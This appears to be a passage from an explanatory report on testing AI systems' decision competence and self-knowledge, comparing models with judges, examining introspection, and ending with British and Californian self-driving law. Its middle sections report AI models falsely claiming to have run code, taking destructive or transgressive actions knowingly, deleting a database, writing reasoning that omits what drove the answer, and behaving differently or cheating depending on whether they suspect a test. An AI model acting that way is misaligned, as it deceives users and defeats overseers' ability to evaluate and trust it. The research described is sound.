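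The researchers then used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. According to 404 Media, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two versions of a question, while the gap for four language models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. Even the most consistent model's gap was about twice that of people.

The bias towards inaction would matter more in a trustee than in a bystander. English and American law generally doesn't require bystanders to rescue anyone, but a trustee who ignores a falling investment may have to pay for the loss.

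Huang (2026) objects that reversing a question can't show why a model's answers are inconsistent. A model that answers "no" to both a question and its reverse may have unstable moral views, but it may also favour the word "no" or whichever answer comes second. He therefore varies the direction of the question, the order of the answers and their labels separately. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that labels alone can greatly affect models' moral choices, which shifted when the options changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about the models' moral judgments do not hold up.

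The cause makes little difference to someone who acts on the answer, since a patient whose treatment stops is no better off if the model was merely biased toward answering "no". But the cause affects the remedy. If the problem is the yes-or-no format, a developer could have the system describe what it would do, or ask it both versions of the question and refer any contradiction to a person.

Researchers have also tested models for biases that psychologists first found in people, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that models gave answers consistent with such biases in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Using a larger model or giving more detailed instructions often made these answers less common.

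### Like cases, with judges for comparison

The best comparisons between AI systems and people use experiments that legal scholars had already run on real judges. In one, 31 US federal judges heard a simulated appeal by a general whom a war-crimes tribunal had convicted of aiding atrocities. Some judges read that the general regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while others read that he showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. Under the law in the case, this difference should not have affected their decision on whether he had aided the crimes.

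Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, 25 times in each version, and compared it with the judges and with law students who had taken part in a later experiment. When the precedent supported the conviction, the three groups upheld it at these rates:

| | Unrepentant general | Remorseful general |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 100% | 40% |
| Law students | 92% | 91% |
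| GPT-4o | 96% | 100% |

The judges treated the two generals very differently, while the students and the model treated them almost the same. Only about eight judges saw each version, so the 40% figure is rough. Remorse may also be somewhat relevant, since a judge might take it as a clue to the general's intent.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, then repeated a more ordinary experiment. A woman suffers $750,000 of pain and other non-economic harm in a car accident while a friend is driving. Kansas law would cap her damages for this harm at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming court must follow a rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota court follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which in the experiment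 meant the state where both people lived.

The experiment varied the court, the place of the accident and which of the two people seemed more deserving, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. This gave eight versions, and GPT-5 decided each one 25 times. It chose the legally expected answer in all 200 runs.

| | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
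| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges had 50 minutes and worked without the clerks and colleagues who would normally help them. Each judge also decided only one version, so we can't tell from the 52% whether any of them would have decided the same case differently on another day. GPT-5 had no failures in 200 runs, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1.5%, but those runs covered only eight versions of one lawsuit, so we can infer little about how it would decide a custody case.

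Judges also differ from one another in their ordinary work. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted statistical models to individual judges' past decisions and applied them to other judges' cases. The models that fitted one judge's decisions well made far more errors on those of two colleagues, although some pairs of judges seemed to decide similarly.

Other tests have found that personal details do influence language models, although the two Posner and Saran experiments might suggest otherwise. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine models faced ethical dilemmas involving people with different protected attributes, such as race and sex. All nine showed significant biases, and the favoured groups varied with the model and the dilemma. In Posner and Saran's experiments, the models decided lawsuits in which a legal rule settled the answer, and personal details may have more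 influence when there is no such rule.

### Tests borrowed from economics

Economists call choices rational if they are consistent with one another, whatever the person wants. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a standard test of this. In each of 25 rounds, a system divides 100 points between two accounts, only one of which, picked at random, pays out. The value of a point in each account changes from round to round.

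Suppose that in one round a point is worth $2 in the red account and $1 in the blue. The system puts 20 points in red and 80 in blue, so it will receive either $40 from red or $80 from blue. In the next round the values swap, and it puts 80 points in red and 20 in blue, so it will receive either $80 from red or $40 from blue. In each round, it could have got the other round's pair of payouts with 80 points and had 20 left to increase them. No stable preference that values more money fits both choices. Economists measure such contradictions with an efficiency index, which is 1 if there are none. Here it would be 0.8, because the system in effect wasted a fifth of its points.

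*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 tests of this kind, covering choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. The tests were fairly easy, with two goods and a limited number of rounds. A later study found that telling models to act as a particular specialist, such as a biotechnology expert, made their choices substantially less consistent. This is another reason to test an AI trustee with the instructions it will have in use.

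More recent findings are similarly mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applied six checks to models choosing between investments, including transitivity (the tea-and-coffee rule) and whether adding an irrelevant option changes a choice. The models were largely coherent about risk and return, but economically irrelevant features of the question could affect their answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise finds that results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

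A system can pass such a test without deciding sensibly, however. One that put all 100 points in the red account every round would get a perfect index, because its choices would fit those of someone who cares only about red. A trustee who invested that way would soon be sued. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the broader argument in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

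### Consistently wrong

GPT-4.1's result in the car-accident experiment shows that consistency alone proves little. It followed the law in every South Dakota case and in none of the Wyoming cases. It seems to have always applied the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the court's own rule was. Overall, it followed the law in 50% of cases, almost the same as the judges' 52%, but its decisions were completely predictable while the judges' were hard to predict.

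A consistent mistake is easier to find than a random one, and a developer who found it could probably correct it, but until then it may do more harm. Sixty judges with different habits will make different mistakes, and a litigant who loses before one may win on appeal before others. If one model decided every case, the same mistake would affect everyone, including people whose appeals went to another copy of the model.

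Using more models as a check may not help much. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three leading models from different companies graded legal analyses of human-rights cases. They ranked the systems that produced the analyses in much the same way, but their grades correlated only weakly with the consensus of human graders (0.16 to 0.33), a result the paper summarizes as "reliability is not validity". The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the human graders barely agreed with one another about how comprehensive an analysis was, which left little consensus for the models to match.

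Consistency is only modest evidence that an AI system decides competently. The best argument for counting it is that inconsistency on a clear case is strong evidence against competence. If a trustee pays the widow more whenever her name comes first on the page, her needs can't fully explain the payment, however well the trustee's letter describes them. Doctors who assess a patient's capacity likewise treat repeated, unexplained changes of mind as a warning sign.

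### Good reasons to break a pattern

Some of the judges' departures from the law may have been good judgment. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard always requires a court to apply the law of the state where both people lived. One judge chose Kansas law because the car rental, the accident and the plaintiff's medical treatment all took place there, which is at least a reasonable reading of "most significant relationship". The real gap between the judges and GPT-5 may therefore be smaller than the gap in their scores.

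The judges also seem to have disliked the cap itself. They applied it in 31% of cases, though the expected answer was to apply it in 46%, and they avoided it more under the flexible standard than under the rule. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges were trying to do justice to a badly injured woman. In 2019, after the experiment was run in 2017 and 2018, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap as unconstitutional. Fewer such caps might have been struck down if every judge had always applied them without discomfort.

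At least in the Wyoming cases, there is a strong argument for applying the law strictly. A judge who thinks a cap is unjust can say so in a written opinion, and a higher court can then consider the argument. If the judge instead quietly picks the other state's law, the defendant has no chance to answer, and the next plaintiff may get a judge who applies the cap. In his lecture, Posner compared the models' strictness with that of law students and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. Many people might prefer a law student to a judge whose rulings they can't predict, at least in a routine case about which state's law applies.

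Some jobs call for variety. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool is no use if it offers the same ideas every time, and that an agent with several ways of doing a task may cope better with obstacles. A trustee can also properly change its mind when it learns something new. But neither point excuses a system that approves a refund request and later denies the same request without new information.

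By repeating the unusual case too, a tester can often tell whether an agent broke a rule for a good reason or at random. Suppose the repairs agent normally obeys its $200 limit but calls a $260 plumber when water is running towards a fuse box and nobody can turn off the supply. If it does so in all 50 runs of that case, but in none of 50 runs where the water is only dripping into a bucket, it is responding to the danger. If it calls the plumber in about half the runs of each version, its correct decisions in the emergency were luck.

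## Do AI systems know what they are deciding and why?

Repeated trials can show that a repairs agent exceeds its spending limit only in emergencies, but not whether it knew it was exceeding the limit or could say afterwards why it did so. Experiments suggest that language models have some of this kind of knowledge and can improve with practice. But the knowledge is still unreliable, and when models explain an answer, they often leave out something that changed it.

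### Four abilities to test

Decision-awareness is easier to test in parts, each of which roughly matches something the law looks for in people.

| Part | What the law looks for in people | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising that one is making a choice | Knowing the nature of one's act, and appreciating that the facts apply to one's own situation | See whether the system can tell its own decisions from ones somebody else inserted |
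| Foreseeing consequences | Understanding the reasonably foreseeable results of deciding either way | Have the system predict the results before it acts, then compare them with what happens |
| Knowing one's confidence | Awareness of a risk, which recklessness requires | Compare the system's stated confidence with how often it is right |
| Reporting what drove the choice | A trustee's good faith, or an employer's real reason for rejecting an applicant | Change something that affects the choice, and see whether the explanation changes too |

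A system can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database described the consequences very well, but only after the deletion.

### Recognising one's own act

The law generally doesn't blame people for movements they didn't control, such as a reflex kick. In a loosely similar way, a language model may not control all of its reply, because developers can write part of it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this technique to test several of Anthropic's Claude models. In one trial, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, Claude Opus 4.1 said the word was an accident.

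Lindsey then repeated the trial, but at a point before the planted word, added the pattern associated with "bread" to the model's activations, which are the numbers that pass through its network as it processes text. The model then accepted the word as intentional. It therefore seems to check its earlier internal state when deciding whether it meant to say something. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most clearly, and some other models did so to a lesser degree.

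This is a small part of what a court would want, since recognising that a stray word was unintended is much easier than recognising a decision to spend somebody's money. The experiment also shows that anyone who can alter a model's activations can give it a false record of having intended something.

Anthropic has looked for signs that its models recognise more serious acts. The *System Card* (2026) it published with Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that turns the model's activations at one point in a text into an English description. An AI investigator used the tool on conversations that monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. In some, the model did something that it internally represented as against the rules, then described it as routine. In others, it took a serious step that the user hadn't asked for, while internally representing the user as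 having approved it.

A court would treat a person very differently in these two cases, though it might not be able to distinguish them by conduct alone. One looks like knowing wrongdoing, and the other is closer to taking the wrong coat from a restaurant by mistake.

In a third example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game in a session where it could not run code. It reported that "in my runs" the new version won decisively. According to the tool's description of its activations at that point, the model "never actually ran it in the session". If the description is right, the model was closer to lying than to misremembering.

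That condition may not hold, because a machine-written description of activations could be wrong or embellished. The investigator was also a Claude model, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic report, warns that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. Monitoring had already flagged the conversations, so they don't show how common any of this is. Still, Anthropic had reported something similar in June 2026 about Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them", which bears on one of the two questions in the insanity defence, whether the defendant knew the act was wrong.

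### Foreseeing consequences

Researchers seem to have studied foresight in AI agents much less than self-report. Chiappetta and Mahari include foresight as a dimension of their test, but they haven't yet validated the test.

A direct experiment would be fairly easy to design. Before each step it can't undo, the agent would write down what will happen if it goes ahead and what will happen if it doesn't. In half the runs, the database it is about to delete would be live, and in the other half it would be a spare copy that nobody needs. An agent that predicts disaster in both cases hasn't foreseen the harm in the live one, because its prediction doesn't depend on which database it is deleting. The tester would also need runs without the written prediction, because having to think about consequences might make an agent more careful than it would be in normal use.

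The tester should also check whether the prediction affects what the agent does. An agent that correctly predicts that deleting the live database will cause a 30-hour outage, and deletes it anyway, has the foresight that the law requires for blame, but it isn't fit to manage databases.

### Knowing when one might be wrong

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. For example, it is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had language models answer questions, then asked them how likely each of their answers was to be true. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), larger models were well calibrated about their own answers, and researchers could train several models to predict whether they knew an answer. These predictions were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question,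 where a trustee would need them most.

Later results are mixed. In 2025, Maxime Griot and colleagues found that models answering medical questions often gave a confident answer even when none of the options was correct, an error that would make even a very knowledgeable doctor dangerous.

To be useful, an AI system's confidence must be well calibrated and also show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI trustee answers 100 letters and gets 90 right. If it says it is 90% sure every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its confidence which letters to check. Suppose instead that it is 98% sure of 80 letters and 58% sure of the other 20, and is right at those rates. It is equally well calibrated, but a person who checked only those 20 would find about eight of the ten mistakes.

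How readily a system admits ignorance also depends on how its developer trained it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so the net scores were about the same. Mythos 5.1 may guess more without knowing any less. A trustee usually does more harm by making a mistake than by declining to answer, so a regulator might want a system that declines more often than its users would like.

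Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that knowing whether an answer is right differs from knowing how one reached it. A model could judge whether its answer is right by reading it over, as an outside reader might. A borrower who asks a bank why it rejected her application wants to know what the decision depended on.

### Asking a model what it weighed

Early experiments tested whether models know anything about their own behaviour. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses, and each did so better than other models trained on its behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues note that a model could do this by computing its response internally and then describing it, without knowing why it would respond that way. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices that never mentioned risk-taking, and the models then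 described themselves as risk-seeking. A model they trained to write insecure code wrote, "The code I write is insecure."

Plunkett and colleagues wanted to know whether models could be more precise. They made up 100 imaginary decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a condo. The options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor space, and each decision-maker had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. Macbeth might love low ceilings. If $x_i$ is an option's score on attribute $i$ and $\omega_i$ is the weight, he picks whichever option has the higher total:

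$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i x_i$$

The experiment then had four steps:

1. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini trained on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. The training examples never stated the weights.
2. Each model made 5,000 new choices, from which the researchers estimated the weights it was really using.
3. In separate conversations, so that it couldn't look back at its choices, each model said how heavily it was weighting each attribute.
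4. The researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half.

They also asked the original models, which had never seen the choices, to state the weights. If those models had done well, the reports could have been guesses about what people usually like. The table shows the correlation between stated and real weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

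| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New kinds of choice, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New kinds of choice, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The last two rows matter most for practical use, because they concern preferences the models already had. Practice on one set of preferences made the models better at reporting others.

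But a correlation of 0.54 means the stated weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the real ones. Even at 0.75, they account for only 56%. If a bank's program explained its loan decisions this accurately, its explanations would be much better than nothing, but some would seriously mislead borrowers.

Plunkett and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may not have introspected. Training a model to choose like Macbeth might separately teach it to describe itself like Macbeth. This wouldn't matter to a borrower as long as the description was accurate, but an update might change how the system chooses without changing how it describes itself, and the description would then be wrong.

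Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, give some support to the less impressive explanation. They produced accurate self-description with about the smallest adjustment that a common training method allows, and reproduced nearly all of the effect by adding a single pattern to the model's activations. The ability was specific to each task, so a tester who found that an AI trustee described its investment choices accurately would also have to test its descriptions of its payments to the widow. If practice with true reports makes a model's self-descriptions more accurate, practice with flattering ones could presumably make them less accurate, which is a reason not to leave this training entirely to the company that might be sued.

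### Changing the thought to see if the report changes

Lindsey sets four conditions for a self-report to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. The model must not have inferred the report from its own earlier output, and it must have registered the state in some way before describing it. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence for the last condition.

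To test whether models' reports depend on their internal states, Lindsey injected "thoughts" into the models. For example, the difference between a model's activations on text in capital letters and on ordinary text gives a pattern for "all caps". Lindsey told the model that someone might have injected a thought, added the pattern in only some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. In one trial, Opus 4.1 immediately said that it noticed an injected thought, which seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It said this before the pattern had affected its words, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from what it had written.

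Opus 4 and 4.1 managed this about 20% of the time, with the injection at the best place in the network and at the best strength. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable", and the setting was very artificial. The result does show that a model's report can depend on its internal state, but a court couldn't rely on an ability that fails about 80% of the time.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

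Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks like the record a court would want, but in a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, it often left out what had changed the answer. Chen's team gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%.

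A model's reasoning may leave out influences that look helpful more often than ones that look harmful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The helpful hints may matter more in legal disputes. If a trustee buys shares on an inside tip, for example, the tip is very good information, but it is also what an investigator would be looking for.

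*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions, which avoids the possible objection that planted hints are a trick. If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time, at least one of those arguments didn't produce the answer. Models that reason at length did better than others but still weren't entirely faithful.

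In one case described in Anthropic's internal analysis of Mythos 5.1, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but its activations suggested that it had decided to act before it began reasoning. A judge who read only the written reasoning would see careful deliberation, which might count in the system's favour.

### People misreport their reasons too

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected, sometimes mentioning features that only that face had. The researchers called this choice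 blindness. In a later survey on moral questions, many people argued for the opposite of the answer they had just given.

Opus 4.1 disowned the planted word "bread" until Lindsey altered its activations, but this doesn't show that the model knows its own choices better than people do. "Bread" was obviously out of place, while the faces in a pair were often fairly similar.

Plunkett and colleagues make a closer comparison, with studies in which psychologists also asked people to state the weights behind their decisions. The best correlation found in people is about 0.80, not far above the 0.74 that GPT-4o reached after special training, but other studies have found people much less accurate.

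If people can answer for their decisions without knowing what drove them, it seems unfair to require perfect self-knowledge of an AI system. But legal accountability doesn't depend on people's explanations being reliable. When an employer says that a rejected applicant lacked experience, a court can look at whom the employer hired instead. The human evidence therefore mainly shows that self-report is weak evidence for both people and machines, and that courts are right to check it against conduct.

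That check is easier with a machine, because a tester can rerun a loan application with one detail changed, as in the consistency tests, and see whether the decision depended on that detail without relying on the program's explanation. The explanation is still useful because it can suggest which details to change. If it never mentions the applicant's postcode, but changing the postcode changes the decision, the explanation has left out something the decision depended on.

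### None of this measures consciousness

These experiments test whether a system has accurate information about its own choices and can use or report it. A system could pass all of them without feeling anything. Failing them wouldn't rule out feeling either, since a dog in pain presumably feels a great deal but couldn't rate its preferences on a numerical scale.

Lindsey says the injection experiments don't address subjective experience. Experience is also much harder to check. Plunkett and colleagues could compare the models' reports with weights they had estimated from the models' choices, but nobody has an independent measure of what, if anything, it is like to be a language model. Anthropic says it remains "deeply uncertain" whether Claude has morally relevant experiences. In interviews, Mythos 5.1 most often raised the concern that its reports might be invalid because training might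 have taught it to give positive answers.

As in Solum's trustee example, we can judge whether a system can do a job without resolving this uncertainty, though it matters for whether the system deserves rights.

### Systems that recognise a test

The most serious threat to any test of decision-awareness is that the system may realise it is being tested and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked questions designed to reveal whether they could tell the two apart. Given one record of each kind, a model would rank the test as more test-like roughly 75% to 90% of the time. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from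 almost no test-awareness to nearly the American level within months.

Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked whether they are being tested. Models can also consider this unprompted, and they don't always say so. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 talked for many simulated months with a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well and nobody mentioned a test, but its activations suggested that it was treating the conversation as a graded exercise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's readings connected test-awareness to a concrete choice in over two-fifths of its audit conversations with the newer Mythos 5.2, compared with about a third for earlier models. These audits use staged and often extreme scenarios, so they don't show how often models suspect a test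 in ordinary work.

As cheema complains, Anthropic's report doesn't estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Evidence from other sources points in both directions. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that its good conduct depended partly on suspecting a test.

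Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for moved its score substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong. Some models seem to do badly because they guess the purpose wrongly, like a job applicant who thinks the interviewer wants boldness when the job calls for caution.

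A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) fits this finding. The task gave the model an obvious chance to cheat, and in some runs the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. That line told the model what the test was for as well as that it was being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the slightly older Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

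Some evaluators have responded by withholding results. Anthropic did not report one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 in full because the model's responses often stated that the scenarios seemed to be tests, and Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a leading model for the same reason.

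The problem is worse for some parts of decision-awareness than for others. Patients know when a doctor is assessing their capacity, but this doesn't spoil the assessment, because it doesn't help them understand the doctor's explanation. Similarly, recognising a test shouldn't help a model state weights it has no information about, though the model could pretend to know less than it does. Recognition is a much bigger problem when a test measures what a system usually does, such as whether it asks before deleting a database or admits that it acted on a tip. A system that works out what a test is for has also shown some understanding of its own situation, which is awkward for sceptics.

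Making tests more realistic helps only up to a point. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, proposes having the new model continue real conversations from which identifying details have been removed. But Li and colleagues found that models judged records differently depending on which company's model had written the replies, even after another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. An agent about to move money can also check whether the bank account exists, which could reveal a test.

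Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly. A regulator could do the same with an AI trustee by comparing its decisions in the test with a random sample of its decisions from its first months of work, when a human trustee could still reverse them. If the two differed too much, the regulator would withdraw the pass.

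## A competence test with legal force: automated driving

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* already sets a competence test for one kind of machine. The government must decide that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before authorising it to do so, and can withdraw the authorisation later. Authorisation also shifts responsibility for how the vehicle drives from the person in the driving seat to a company, not to the vehicle itself.

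### How responsibility moves

The scheme has five steps:

1. The transport secretary writes a statement of safety principles, which takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall.
2. A vehicle must satisfy the self-driving test. Its makers must intend it to travel autonomously, which means that equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road ready to step in. It must also be able to do this to an acceptably safe standard, and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.
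3. If the transport secretary thinks the vehicle passes, they can authorise it for particular places and circumstances. A car might pass on motorways in dry weather and fail in a town centre at night.
4. A company becomes the "authorised self-driving entity", with general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass. It should have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job. If the car can travel with nobody ready to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey.
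5. While the system is driving, anyone in a position to take over is the "user-in-charge", and commits no offence arising from the way the car drives.

If an authorised car drives itself through a red light, the government can fine the company and order it to prevent similar offences and compensate road users who suffered as a result. A single traffic offence is also sufficient grounds to suspend or withdraw the authorisation. An earlier section asked when an AI trustee's pass should expire after an update. For cars, the Act deals with this by giving the company a continuing duty to keep the vehicle up to standard.

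The user-in-charge still has some duties under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, so who answers depends on what went wrong.

| What happens | Who answers |
|---|---|
| The car speeds while driving itself | The company |
| The user-in-charge is drunk | The user |
| The car signals that the user must take over, the user ignores it past the deadline, and the car then breaks the law | Usually the user, unless the car failed to handle the missed handover as its authorisation required |
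| The user tampers with the car so that it drives itself somewhere it has no authorisation to, and it speeds | The user |
| The company withholds safety information it had to provide, and someone dies in the kind of crash the information would have warned of | The company, and possibly its managers, who could face up to 14 years in prison |

Compensation is mostly handled separately. A 2018 Act makes the insurer pay when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

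### An imaginary driver with no provable state of mind

A car can't commit an offence, so the 2024 Act uses a legal fiction. A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" when it does something that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. Anyone applying this test must assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary person's mental state.

Speeding and careless driving still count. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a driver meant to speed, and courts judge careless driving against what they would expect of a competent and careful driver. Injuring someone with intent doesn't count, because a prosecutor would have to prove the intent.

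The Act therefore tests decision competence but not decision-awareness. It can omit awareness because most driving offences already let a court convict without establishing the driver's state of mind.

### What the car would have to do

In June 2026 the government published ten draft safety principles in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). A self-driving vehicle should:

- follow traffic law and the Highway Code
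- stay under control, including during unexpected events
- predict, detect and respond to hazards
- adapt to the road and the weather
- behave predictably
- improve road safety for everyone, without shifting risk disproportionately onto any group
- interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk
- respond safely to the emergency services
- drive itself only within the limits it was designed for
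- suit the territory where it operates

The ninth principle comes closest to self-knowledge, since under it a vehicle should recognise its limits and have a strategy for when it might exceed them. The government considered adding explainability but decided other parts of the regulations could deal with it better.

It also rejected a numerical target, such as requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to give statistically significant results soon, and crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a new vehicle. The draft instead relies on behaviour that examiners can observe in simulations, on tracks and on real roads. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles.

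The government expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to make the roads safer, which is plausible but not guaranteed. A human driving test can be short because the examiner can assume a lot about the candidate, such as that someone who sees a ball roll into the road will think of the child chasing it. A machine could drive the test route without error and still lack that kind of knowledge.

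People disagree about whether the benchmark is high enough. When an earlier government proposed it, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. The average driver is a lower standard than the benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

### How much of this is law yet

Very little of this applies on the road yet. At the end of May 2026, the official copy of the Act still marked all of Part 1, which contains the self-driving test, as not in force. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that Parliament will not receive them until 2027. So nobody has the user-in-charge immunity yet, and a driver who trusts the car and looks away is still to blame for what it does.

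Since May 2026, one part of the Act has allowed companies to apply for permits to run driverless passenger services. In September, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) found that London's first robotaxi service, which uses Wayve's technology on Uber, was not using one of these permits. Its cars have ordinary private-hire licences, so the law requires a human driver. A month later, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that no fully driverless passenger service had yet launched in Europe.

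### California's notices

California has had driverless taxis for years. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn. There was nobody inside to ticket, so they told the company and let the car go.

A state law that took effect in July 2026 fills this gap. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is not itself a fine, but it has force because the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit, which matters far more to a company with a large fleet than the price of a ticket.

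The two systems differ mainly in who judges beforehand whether a vehicle can drive safely and obey the law. California relies heavily on the manufacturer to certify this, while in Britain a minister would have to reach their own view. Both systems blame a company, and neither requires anyone to ask whether the car knew that the U-turn was illegal.

### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has the most evidence. In *Automated vehicles*, the British government cites two studies of Waymo's cars, both limited to miles driven with nobody at the wheel.

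| | Crash study | Insurance study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | 25.3 million |
| What it counted | Crashes involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault | Liability claims against Waymo |
| Comparison | Human crash rates in the same cities, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive | Claims against human drivers in the same areas |
| Result | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92% fewer in which pedestrians were hurt | 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries |
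| Authors | Waymo employees | Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re |

Waymo has since reported similar reductions over 127 million miles driven through September 2025. These are large effects, and the two methods have different weaknesses. People often don't report minor crashes, so it is hard to count human crashes fairly, but they rarely fail to report serious injuries. Insurance claims are closer to legal responsibility, because an insurer has a financial reason to dispute a claim when its driver did nothing wrong. The main weakness of both studies is that Waymo supplied the data and helped write them.

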